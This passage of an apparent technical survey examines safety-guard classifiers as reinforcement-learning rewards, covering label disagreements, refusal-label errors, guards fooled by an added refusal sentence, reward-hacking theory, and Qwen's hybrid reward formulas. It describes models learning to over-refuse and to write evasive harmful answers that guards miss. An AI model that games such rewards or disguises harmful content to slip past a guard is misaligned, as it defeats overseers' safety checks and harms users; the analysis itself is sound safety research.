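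The Qwen team's Controversial grade marks texts on which a strict guard and a loose one disagreed. The technical report contradicts itself about the two guards' training data, probably because it swaps their proportions by mistake. This mistake wouldn't affect which texts were graded Controversial, since the guards disagree about the same texts whichever one is called strict.

To measure the effect of the grade, the team also trained a guard that could answer only Safe or Unsafe. These averages come from its published scores, before a final round of label cleaning:

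| | Safe/Unsafe only | With Controversial, strict | With Controversial, loose | Better mode for each set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven prompt sets | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 | 89.4 |
| Seven response sets | 82.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 83.4 |

On prompts, neither mode beats the simpler guard on average, so the grade helps only if the developer knows which mode suits the service. On responses, strict mode scores about a point higher than the simpler guard, but almost all of that gain comes from the set with reasoning traces. Without that set, strict mode averages 83.2 and the simpler guard 83.0. The grade is useful for adapting a filter to different services, but these results give little reason to expect it to make a reward much more accurate.

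Comparing datasets mixes differences in labelling policy with differences in the texts. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of policy by labelling the same texts under three sets of rules. Its benchmark has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses, each with one of five severity grades from benign to extreme. The strict rules allow only benign text, the moderate rules also allow low severity, and the loose rules allow everything below high severity.

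Ding and colleagues tuned a separate threshold on Qwen3Guard's unsafe probability for each set of rules. The guard's F1 was still 19.2% lower on prompts and 14.8% lower on responses under its worst set of rules than under its best. They conclude that adjusting the threshold is not enough to adapt a guard trained on two labels.

Part of the fall, however, occurs because F1 depends on the share of texts that are unsafe. Half of the texts are benign and the other four grades have equal shares, so 50% of the texts are unsafe under the strict rules but only 25% under the loose ones. A guard with 90% recall that wrongly flagged 10% of safe texts would have an F1 of 90 under the strict rules and 82 under the loose ones, with no change in its ability to tell safe from unsafe. The rest of the fall suggests that the guard's probability is a poor measure of severity. A developer who used it as a graded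 reward could penalise mild and extreme responses almost equally.

Merging several labels into one can create further disagreements. *CourtGuard* (2026) makes this point about WildGuard's test data, which has separate labels for the prompt, the response and refusal. When a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the prompt is harmful and the response is not, so a single verdict on the whole exchange can match either the prompt label or the response label, but not both.

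### Category labels

The Qwen team tested the guard's category labels on unsafe texts that people had sorted by kind of harm. Most of the prompts came from WildGuard's data and most of the responses from BeaverTails. The team added examples from Aegis 2.0 for categories that had too few. The results are in a confusion matrix, a table that compares each text's correct category with the one the guard assigned. Correct labels lie on the diagonal, and the other cells show which categories the guard confuses.

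Qwen3Guard-4B did well on most categories but poorly on copyright, which the team attributes to a shortage of examples. Copyright may also be harder to judge from text alone. A guard can recognise bomb-making instructions from their content, but song lyrics don't show whether a chatbot had permission to reproduce them, and the guard may not recognise them as lyrics.

A wrong category matters only to a reward that uses the category label, which the guard-only and hybrid rewards don't.

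*Shieldstral* introduces a harder category test, with 52 narrow categories in 12 broad groups. A language model rewrote harmless texts into pairs of unsafe texts, one fitting the category in question and the other fitting a closely related category. The guard model classified each text as fitting the category in question or not. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored 94.1, Nemotron-3.5-Safety-4B 91.8 and Shieldstral 91.3. A different model checked the answers, so the test measures agreement with other models more than with people.

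Qwen3Guard-8B had F1 scores of 62.6 on physical harm, 66.2 on sexual abuse and 67.5 on hate and harassment. On evenly balanced pairs, a guard that flagged everything would have 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 67. The results therefore look like those of a guard that flags both texts as unsafe, as its safety label is meant to do, without separating the categories. They provide little evidence about how well its category label works.

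gpt-oss-safeguard-20B had a similar problem in one area. It scored 90.1 on hate speech and 94.5 on discrimination, but only 65.0 on the wider category of attacks on groups, where the contrasting texts attacked individuals. It scored 68.2 when the question was about attacks on individuals. Both scores are close to 67, so it probably flagged most attacks whoever the target was. A developer who wanted to reward a chat model for avoiding one kind of attack but not the other would need to test that exact distinction first.

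### Refusal labels

Qwen3Guard-4B detects nearly all refusals in WildGuardTest, with a recall of 98.4%. Its precision is 83.3%, so about one in six of the responses it labels as refusals are not refusals according to the test labels. The 0.6B and 8B versions have similar precision, at 83.1% and 82.7%. Larger models normally make fewer careless errors, so this similarity suggests that all three learned a broader definition of refusal than the one used to label the test.

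People also disagree about what counts as a refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared WildGuard's refusal label with the judgments of three people. WildGuard labelled some responses as refusals when the people were divided. In these responses, the chatbot asked for clarification, mentioned a limit on its abilities before giving partial help, or answered by correcting a false premise.

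In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) had two people label responses from small chat models. The two agreed only moderately on what counted as a refusal, with a kappa of 0.425 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Measured against the reconciled labels, WildGuard found 95.2% of the refusals with 83.3% precision. Because there were only 86 responses, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%. A simple search for refusal phrases found only a third of the refusals, partly because one family of models wrote apostrophes differently from the search list.

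Precision can be much higher when the responses are clearer. *DDOR* (2026), which studies over-refusal, had three safety experts check 400 verdicts by Qwen3Guard-0.6B. The experts agreed with 194 of the guard's 200 refusal labels and found no refusals among the other 200 responses.

Results for the same guard on the same benchmark also differ between papers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 84.6 for Qwen3Guard-8B's refusal label on WildGuardTest, while the Qwen team's report gives 90.0. The guard's recall in the 2026 paper was 99.6%, which implies a precision of about 74%, so about a quarter of the responses it labelled as refusals were not refusals. The two papers' F1 scores for WildGuard nearly match, at 88.5 and 88.6 respectively, so the test data alone probably doesn't explain the difference for Qwen3Guard.

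These errors affect the hybrid reward, which gives a refusal at most −5 however helpful it is. If the guard labels clarifying questions and corrections as refusals, training will discourage them along with real refusals. The guard's high recall means that few plain refusals would avoid the penalty, at least if they resemble the ones in the tests.

### Refusal wording and the safety label

Feng and colleagues audited two datasets that developers use to train guards. In WildGuardMix, which Ai2 used for WildGuard, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts have the label "unharmful". In GR-Train, the training set of the GuardReasoner family of guards, only 114 of 19,750 refusals have the label "harmful". This pattern arises because developers usually collect safe responses, mostly refusals, from chat models with safety training and harmful responses from models without it.

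A guard trained on such data can learn that refusal wording means a response is safe. That is usually true, but a response can open with a refusal and then give the harmful information anyway. Feng and colleagues tested how much guards depend on the wording by adding one refusal sentence to each of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest. They tried three refusal sentences and, for comparison, three sentences that didn't refuse, including an unrelated fact. Their failure rate is the share of all harmful responses that a guard first labelled harmful but then labelled harmless after at least one of the three additions.

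| Guard | Failure rate, refusal sentence at start | Failure rate, comparison sentence at start |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | 4.9% | 3.6% |

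Without the refusal sentences, WildGuard caught only 67.4% of the harmful responses, and adding the sentences reversed 56% of those correct verdicts. A fuller refusal had a stronger effect than a fragment of one. The effect also depended on where the refusal appeared, but moving it did not reliably reduce failures. Refusal wording at the end of a response raised Qwen3Guard-0.6B's failure rate to 16.7% and, on the Aegis 2.0 test set, WildGuard's to 59.4%.

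The last two guards in the table, both from NVIDIA, were trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 added safe responses that do more than refuse, for example by explaining the danger or offering a safer alternative. These probably helped, but the guards also differ in other ways, and Feng and colleagues did not train the same guard with and without the added responses. They also didn't test Qwen3Guard-4B, the guard behind the Qwen team's rewards, but the results for the smaller and larger versions suggest that it has a modest weakness.

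The refusal label would not reliably catch these failures. When refusal wording changed Qwen3Guard-8B's verdict from harmful to harmless, the model's refusal label changed to Yes only 18.6% of the time. The hybrid reward gives a response its full helpfulness score if it is labelled as neither unsafe nor a refusal.

Refusal wording can also distort a measurement of the trained model's safety. If a share *π* of responses is harmful, and a guard has recall *s* and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless responses, the measured share of harmful responses is

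$$m = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Abbas and colleagues use an equivalent formula to study compressed models. They point out that a constant error can shrink a real change but can't create one, as long as the measurement is better than chance. They add that an error that differs between the two versions can make a change appear when there was none.

For example, suppose that 20% of a chat model's responses are harmful and that WildGuard flags 2% of the harmless ones. With its usual recall of 67.4%, it flags about 15% of all responses. If the model then learns to open every harmful response with a refusal, WildGuard's recall could fall to about 30%. It would then flag about 7.5% of responses, half as many as before, even though 20% would still be harmful.

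Feng and colleagues also developed a repair that doesn't require retraining the guard. They collected up to 300 examples in which refusal wording had changed the guard's verdict, and 150 ordinary examples whose verdicts they wanted to preserve. They then used an optimisation procedure to find the attention heads and neurons (small components of the network) that contributed most to the error, and set them to zero. This disabled between 0.7% and 8.6% of each guard.

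Across seven guards, the repair cut the mean failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4% when a refusal sentence came at the start of the response. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, but GuardReasoner-1B's was still 11.7%. Mean F1 for harmful responses was 75.3 before the repair and 75.0 after, and no guard's refusal F1 changed by more than 2.1 points. The repair also worked when the sentence appeared elsewhere in the response, and on BeaverTails, which had supplied none of the examples. However, the tests after the repair used the same three refusal sentences as the search for components, so they don't show how well the repaired guards would handle other wording. Reinforcement learning could favour any wording that earned the reward.

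Lenin and colleagues found the same weakness in an earlier version of their guard, which a single refusal sentence could mislead. They addressed it through the training data instead, by adding unsafe responses that first refuse and then comply.

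## What theory predicts when a label becomes a reward

Simple algebra and a guard's error rates are enough to work out which behaviour a reward would favour. The two error rates that matter most are the false positive rate *f*, the share of harmless answers that the guard flags, and the miss rate *m*, the share of harmful answers that it labels Safe.

### Why refusing everything earns the most

Under the guard-only reward, a kind of response earns, on average, the probability that the guard labels it Safe. For a plain refusal, that probability is close to 1. An invented guard with *f* = 3% and *m* = 10% gives these averages:

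| Prompt | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 1 − *f* = 0.97 |
| Harmful | 1 | *m* = 0.10 |

Refusing earns more in both rows, so a model that refuses everything gets the highest possible reward. Even if a more accurate guard brought *f* down to zero, answering a harmless prompt would only earn as much as refusing it, so the reward still wouldn't discourage over-refusal.

The difference on harmless prompts is small, and a KL penalty can hold it in check. The model that maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence gives each response *y* a probability proportional to

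$$p_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same form for a single training step. Training therefore multiplies the odds of refusing rather than answering by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where Δ is the reward for refusing minus the reward for answering. With β = 0.04, the factor is about 2 on harmless prompts and about six billion on harmful ones. A model that initially refused 2% of each kind of prompt would end up refusing about 4% of harmless prompts and practically all harmful ones.

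GRPO weakens this protection because it divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in reward. In groups of eight, the difference of 0.03 becomes about two and a half times as large, and the same model would end up refusing about 12% of harmless prompts. With no KL penalty, the refusal rate would keep drifting toward 100%.

The prediction also assumes that the model sometimes refuses harmless prompts before training, since training can only reinforce responses the model writes. It treats all harmless answers alike, but if the guard never flags cautious ones, the model can earn the full reward by answering cautiously, and refusing everything is only one of several optimal behaviours.

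Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, prove a similar result for a reward that counts citations, legal jargon and words. The reward doesn't depend on whether the response reaches a conclusion, so a model that never commits to one loses no reward. They also trained a small chat model, Qwen3-8B, with this reward on yes-or-no legal questions. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The experiment is not a clean test of the proof, because the reward also favoured length, and responses grew until they filled the 256-token limit, which cut off the line where the answer belonged.

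### What a refusal has to cost

The obvious remedy is to subtract a cost *c* when the model refuses a harmless prompt. Refusing then earns 1 − *c* and answering earns 1 − *f*, so answering wins when

$$c > f$$

For the invented guard, a penalty of 0.05 for refusing is enough on average to make answering harmless questions the better choice. But if that guard flags 20% of harmless answers about drug doses, refusing still earns more reward on that subject. The penalty must exceed the false positive rate on every subject that the developer wants the model to discuss.

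On harmful prompts, a refusal costs nothing and earns 1, while a harmful answer earns *m*. Refusing wins unless the guard misses everything. This version of the reward requires the training program to know which prompts are harmless, though, and a guard's prompt labels contain errors too. A simpler version charges for every refusal, as the Qwen team's hybrid reward does. Refusing a harmful prompt then earns 1 − *c*, which beats a harmful answer only if *c* is below 1 − *m*. Both conditions together give

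$$f < c < 1 - m$$

The invented guard allows any refusal penalty between 0.03 and 0.90. A weaker guard allows a narrower range. Llama Guard 4, which had a recall of 52.5% in one of the benchmark tests, would need a penalty below 0.525. The upper limit matters less if the model can respond to a harmful prompt in a way that is neither harmful nor labeled a refusal. For example, an offer of help with the problem behind the request might earn 1 − *f* and avoid the penalty.

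Errors in the refusal label raise the lower limit on *c*. If the label detects a share *s* of refusals and wrongly marks a share *g* of answers as refusals, answering earns more reward than refusing when *c* exceeds *f*/(*s* − *g*). With *s* = 98% and *g* = 2%, the limit rises only from 0.030 to 0.031. If the label wrongly marks 70% of clarifying questions as refusals, asking one earns more reward than refusing only when *c* exceeds 0.107.

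### When every response gets the same label

A group whose responses all get the same label has no effect on the model, because no reward differs from the group's mean. When each of *n* responses independently has a probability *p* of being Safe, the chance that the group contains both rewards is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

| Probability of Safe | Mixed groups, 8 responses | Mixed groups, 64 responses |
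|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

In Rad and colleagues' idealised model of GRPO with perfect labels, the speed of learning is proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, where $p$ is the share of responses that are good. Learning is fastest when half the responses are good and less than 1% as fast when 99% are. It stops at 0% and 100%, so a model that never writes a safe response to a prompt can't learn to write one from this reward.

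A guard's false positives continue to change the model even after it has become mostly safe. Suppose only one response in 1,000 is still harmful, and the guard catches 90% of harmful responses and flags 3% of harmless ones. About 97% of its flags are then mistakes. In nearly every group that still affects the model, the penalty falls on a harmless answer, and the model can reliably avoid the penalty by refusing.

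Some training programs discard uniform groups. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this. Discarding these groups avoids wasted computation, but it can't supply the missing information. It also gives the remaining groups, including those with false positives, a larger share of each update.

Finer rewards can let the model learn from groups whose responses would otherwise all earn the same reward. For example, in a group of two Controversial and two Unsafe responses, all four earn 0 in strict mode. If Controversial earns 0.5 instead, the Controversial responses get an advantage of +1 and the Unsafe ones get −1, so the model moves towards Controversial responses. This helps on prompts where the model never produces a Safe response, but it has no effect on groups in which every response is Safe.

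A reward based on the guard's probabilities does separate those, but it also strengthens the incentive to refuse. Suppose the guard gives a refusal an unsafe probability of 0.001 and a harmless answer 0.02. The refusal gets the higher reward every time, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference. Without that division, the difference stays at 0.019, and a larger penalty for refusing would reverse it.

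### Random errors and errors that depend on style

If a guard's errors are random, even a mediocre guard should eventually train a safe model. A safe response earns 1 − *f* on average and an unsafe one earns *m*. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - f - m$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index, and it is also the width of the range of workable refusal penalties. Rad and colleagues show that the direction of learning depends only on its sign. The model improves if *J* is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. As long as *J* is positive, errors slow learning but don't change the final result, so a guard with *J* = 0.5 would need roughly twice as much training as a perfect one. In their experiments on Python programming tasks with random errors added to the reward, the model switched from learning to unlearning at *J* = 0, as predicted.

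The final result is the same only without a KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi point out that with a penalty, training settles at a mixture of good and bad responses that depends on *J*, so longer training won't necessarily close the gap.

A developer who knows both error rates can correct for random errors. In a guard's terms, the correction that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests is

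$$\hat r = \frac{r - m}{1 - f - m}$$

which equals the true reward on average. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, so the program has to apply it afterwards. It also treats every response alike, so it can't fix an error that affects only some kinds of text.

Guards do make errors of that sort, as WildGuard's failures on harmful responses with an added refusal sentence showed. Consider an invented guard that catches 95% of harmful answers in a direct style and 60% in an evasive style. If 2% of harmful answers are evasive, its overall recall is

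$$0.98 \times 95\% + 0.02 \times 60\% = 94.3\%$$

If training raises the evasive share to 80%, the recall becomes

$$0.20 \times 95\% + 0.80 \times 60\% = 67\%$$

The guard itself hasn't changed. A benchmark made from the starting model's responses would still give 94.3%.

Training could produce this shift because a direct harmful answer receives an average reward of 0.05 and an evasive one 0.40. Under the KL formula, a β of about 0.066 is enough to raise the evasive share of harmful answers from 2% to 80%. The damage would be limited with the guard-only reward, because refusing still receives a reward of 1 and harmful answers of both kinds would nearly disappear. Most of the few that remained would be evasive.

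The danger is greater when the reward penalizes refusals. At a penalty of *c* = 0.8, a refusal earns 0.20, a direct harmful answer 0.05 and an evasive one 0.40, so the model would learn to answer harmful requests evasively. A developer who relied on the benchmark recall would expect any penalty below 0.94 to be acceptable, but the limit is 0.60. The limit depends on the style that the guard detects worst, which may be too rare for a benchmark to include.

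Whether a rare style spreads depends on more than the guard's error rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any response containing a chosen word. Accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and collapsed to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. "Certainly" tended to open ordinary, mostly correct reasoning, but "python" led the model to write code and make up the code's output.

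Egashira and colleagues identify two conditions that matter: how often the pattern appears at the start of training, and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses with the pattern would get from a correct checker. Rare patterns that accompanied wrong answers usually died out before they could affect training. The model also didn't exploit a word that triggered the error only half the time. These results make the shift to evasive answers less certain, because the evasive style starts out rare and the guard still catches 60% of it.

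They also found that a checker with fewer errors can produce worse models. One checker accepted wrong answers within a margin on either side of the correct number, and training stalled. Another accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it ended up worse. The one-sided error probably pushed them towards consistently high or low answers. The guard with the higher benchmark accuracy could therefore be the worse reward.

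Throughout their review, Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so the review supports predictions about safety labels only indirectly.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trace the modern wording to Keith Hoskin (1996) and many of the ideas to Donald Campbell (1969) and Charles Goodhart (1975).

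In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) strictly defined reward hacking. A reward is hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the reward and lower the true value. In their example, a robot can clean three equally important rooms. If only the attic earns a reward, switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises the reward from 0 to 1 but leaves one clean room instead of two. The guard-only reward is hackable in the same way, because a model that switches from answering harmless prompts to refusing them earns more reward but becomes less useful.

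When a model can choose its behaviour at random, almost every reward is provably hackable, meaning that some change in behaviour raises the reward but lowers the true value. The exceptions are a reward that ranks all behaviours exactly as the true value does, and a reward that never varies. For example, suppose a model chooses the best behaviour half the time and the worst behaviour the other half. A third behaviour might earn the same reward as choosing the best one 60% of the time and the worst one otherwise, but have the same true value as choosing the best one only 40% of the time. Switching from the even mixture to the third behaviour would then raise the reward and lower the true value.

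Language models sample their responses at random, so the theorem is relevant to them. But it only shows that a harmful change exists, not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition may be too strict.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to how developers choose rewards. The reward must correlate with the true value on the starting model's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimisation lowers the true value below the starting model's. By this definition, a model that becomes slightly more evasive but much safer hasn't hacked its reward.

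A high correlation at the start offers little protection against strong optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward and the true acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 under the starting probabilities. Yet the worst output has the highest reward. The KL formula gives the following averages as the penalty becomes weaker:

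| | Mean reward | Mean true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| β = 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| No penalty | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild optimisation mostly moves probability from B to A, which is a real improvement. Stronger optimisation moves it from A to C for only 0.02 more reward. The mean reward rises throughout, so a developer watching only the reward would not notice the problem.

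Laidlaw and colleagues derived a bound on how bad this can get. If *r* is the starting correlation, then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{reward gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The gains are measured in standard deviations of the starting model's scores. Like the KL divergence, χ² measures the distance from the starting model, but it grows much faster when a rare response becomes common. In the three-output example with β = 0.04, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.55 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.76. With no penalty, the bound allows a loss of up to 2.4, and the actual loss is 2.2.

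A developer could estimate the correlation by having people rate a sample of the starting model's responses. The bound also suggests penalising the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence. In the language-model experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, the χ² penalty gave a median true score of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the KL penalty, 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs, but both gave much higher scores than training with no penalty.

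### How the true score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in language models. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large reward model with six billion parameters stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and tracked the large model's score. For reinforcement learning, the results fitted

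$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and then declines. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, which puts the peak further from the starting model, and more training data also helped. Contrary to expectation, a larger language model didn't over-optimise more.

A KL penalty worked like early stopping in these experiments. It kept the model closer to its starting point but didn't give a better true score at any distance from it. The three-output example behaves similarly, because β determines only how far along the curve the model goes.

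Gao and colleagues use an existing classification of Goodhart effects to explain the curve. Random noise in a reward makes the true score rise more slowly than the reward, but under their assumptions it can't make the true score fall. They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Another effect arises when a feature accompanies quality without causing it, as refusal wording does for guards. The classification also covers models that actively manipulate the reward, but Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the formula might fail for stronger ones.

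*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the problem also occurs, and fits the same formula, in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting the objective for response length didn't remove the effect and may have worsened it.

Training can always push a reward model's score higher, but a guard's label can't exceed 1. Once the guard labels every response Safe, all responses in a group get the same reward, and the reward no longer changes the model. The long decline in Gao and colleagues' curve may therefore not occur with a guard-only reward, but the model could already be refusing almost everything by the time training stops. If the reward is the guard's probability of Safe instead of its label, training doesn't have this stopping point.

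### Adding, capping and constraining

The simplest way to combine a guard's label with a helpfulness score is to add a bonus *w* for Safe. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a refusal has 0.2, whether or not the prompt is harmful. With *f* = 3% and *m* = 10%, the average rewards are:

| Prompt | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.2 + *w* | 0.9 + 0.97*w* |
| Harmful | 0.2 + *w* | 0.9 + 0.10*w* |

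Answering harmless prompts and refusing harmful ones are both optimal when *w* is between about 0.8 and 23. This range is wide, but it depends on the helpfulness score having a known maximum. If the score has no upper limit, a harmful answer that scores highly enough can outweigh any fixed bonus.

Capping prevents that by setting a maximum reward for any response that the guard flags. If a flagged response gets 0 and any other response gets its helpfulness score, an answer to a harmless prompt averages 0.87, a refusal 0.2, and an ordinary harmful answer 0.09. But an evasive harmful answer that the guard misses 40% of the time averages 0.36, which is more than a refusal gets. Lowering the cap to −1 brings that average down to −0.24 and lowers the harmless answer's average by only 0.03. The hybrid reward uses similarly low caps. The cap doesn't apply to responses that the guard misses, though,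 so a harmful answer in a style that the guard almost always misses would still get nearly its full helpfulness score.

Developers can also limit optimisation as a whole by clipping large rewards, adding a KL penalty or stopping early. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these measures limit real improvement along with reward hacking, because they don't distinguish between the two.

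Constraining treats safety as a requirement instead of something to trade against helpfulness. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model on people's judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model on their judgments of harm. The cost is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. They wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but this is hard to enforce for all possible responses, so they constrained the average instead:

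$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

Here *R* is the helpfulness reward, *C* is the cost and *d* is a setting that makes the limit stricter or looser. To solve this, they used a Lagrange multiplier λ, an adjustable price on harm:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \left[-\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] + d)\right]$$

Training alternates between updating the model's parameters θ and updating λ. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, which penalizes harm more heavily, and falls when the average cost is below it, which gives helpfulness more influence. The method therefore finds a suitable weight during training, whereas the developer must choose the weight in advance when using the additive reward. It also removes the incentive to refuse everything, since safety beyond the limit adds no reward.

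A guard's label could serve as the cost, with 1 for flagged responses and 0 for all others. The constraint would then limit the flagged share to some threshold τ. False positives count towards that share, so if the guard's false positive rate *f* is 3% and τ is 1%, a model that gives only harmless answers still exceeds the limit. It can comply by answering a third of the prompts and refusing the rest, or by learning to answer in ways that the guard flags less often. A threshold below the false positive rate can bring back the over-refusal that the constraint was meant to avoid.

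An average can also hide serious failures. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) distinguishes a safe average from the safety of each response. With Safe RLHF's costs, nine harmless responses at −1 and one very harmful response at +8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. If every cost is either 0 or 1, harmless responses can't cancel out a harmful one, but a limit of 1% harmful responses across all prompts still allows a model to answer harmfully every time on a subject that makes up 1% of them.

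Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents a method that provides a probabilistic guarantee. The guarantee applies to the cost measured by the cost model. If training has moved the model towards harmful responses that the cost model misses, the measured cost can meet the limit while the real harm exceeds it.

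## Training experiments that reward a chat model with a guard's verdict

In 2025, the Qwen team ran the most direct test of a guard's label as a reward, using its own small chat model, Qwen3-4B. It trained one copy with the guard-only reward and another with the hybrid reward, using labels from Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B for both. The team released the hybrid-reward copy as Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. It trained and tested the model both in non-thinking mode, where the model answers directly, and in thinking mode, where it reasons in writing first.

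### The two reward formulas

The guard labels the reasoning and the answer separately. The guard-only reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the reasoning and the answer are both Safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The hybrid reward also uses a helpfulness score *h* from WorldPM-Helpsteer2, a separate reward model:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

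The first line that applies sets the reward. Because "min" takes the lower of two numbers, an unsafe answer gets −10 whether its helpfulness score is 3 or 30.

The guard-only reward uses strict mode, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* never defines "unsafe" for the hybrid reward. The copy of the model card published by FriendliAI, which hosts the model, mentions a penalty for unsafe content "as detected by Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B" but gives no rule for content labeled Controversial.

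The missing definition can reverse the training signal. The table shows the scores of five responses to the bomb question under both readings, with advantages in brackets. The helpfulness scores are invented.

| Response | Safety label | Refusal label | *h* | Reward if Controversial is unsafe | Reward if Controversial is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line refusal | Safe | Yes | −1 | −5 (+0.14) | −5 (−0.36) |
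| Declines, then offers other help | Safe | Yes | 1 | −5 (+0.14) | −5 (−0.36) |
| Explains the dangers and the law without declining | Safe | No | 2 | 2 (+1.72) | 2 (+1.22) |
| Vague hints at a method | Controversial | No | 1 | −10 (−1.00) | 1 (+1.00) |
| Working instructions | Unsafe | No | 3 | −10 (−1.00) | −10 (−1.50) |

Under the strict reading, training makes the vague hints less likely. Under the loose reading, it makes them more likely and both refusals less likely. The best response under both readings is a safe one that the guard doesn't label as a refusal. The thoughtful refusal gets no more reward than the curt one, because the cap of −5 removes the effect of their difference in helpfulness.

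If a group contains only refusals and unsafe answers, the refusals get −5 and the unsafe answers get −10, so training favours the refusals. A model that can't yet find a safe and useful reply therefore first learns to refuse.

The formula also implies how accurate the guard has to be. Suppose it flags a kind of answer with probability *q*. That answer earns more on average than a refusal when

$$q < \frac{h+5}{h+10}$$

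With *h* = 2, the limit is 58%. Refusing becomes the better choice on a subject only if the guard flags more than 58% of the harmless answers there, so the hybrid reward strongly protects against over-refusal caused by false positives. But the same limit applies to harmful answers, so if the guard flags fewer than 58% of those written in some style, that style earns more than a refusal.

### Training on harmful prompts only

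The training prompts came from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful requests, some direct and some disguised by jailbreak tactics. The team dropped prompts whose eight sampled responses were all safe or all unsafe, which left 13,700 samples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode. The team then trained the model with GSPO.

The filter suits the guard-only reward better than the hybrid one. When all eight responses to a prompt are safe, the guard-only reward gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. But if four are refusals and four are useful replies, the hybrid reward scores the two groups differently. The team discarded such prompts before training, which removed some of the best material for teaching the model to refuse less.

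The team used only the harmful categories of WildJailbreak. The model card describes the refusal penalty as applying to "unnecessary refusals", but the formula doesn't account for whether a refusal is necessary, and every refusal it penalised in training was in response to a prompt from a harmful category. The hybrid reward therefore taught the model to handle harmful requests without refusing them, for instance by writing a requested story but leaving out the dangerous instructions. That may serve users better than a refusal. However, the training prompts gave the model no direct practice at a different skill, recognising when a suspicious-looking request is harmless.

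### Results

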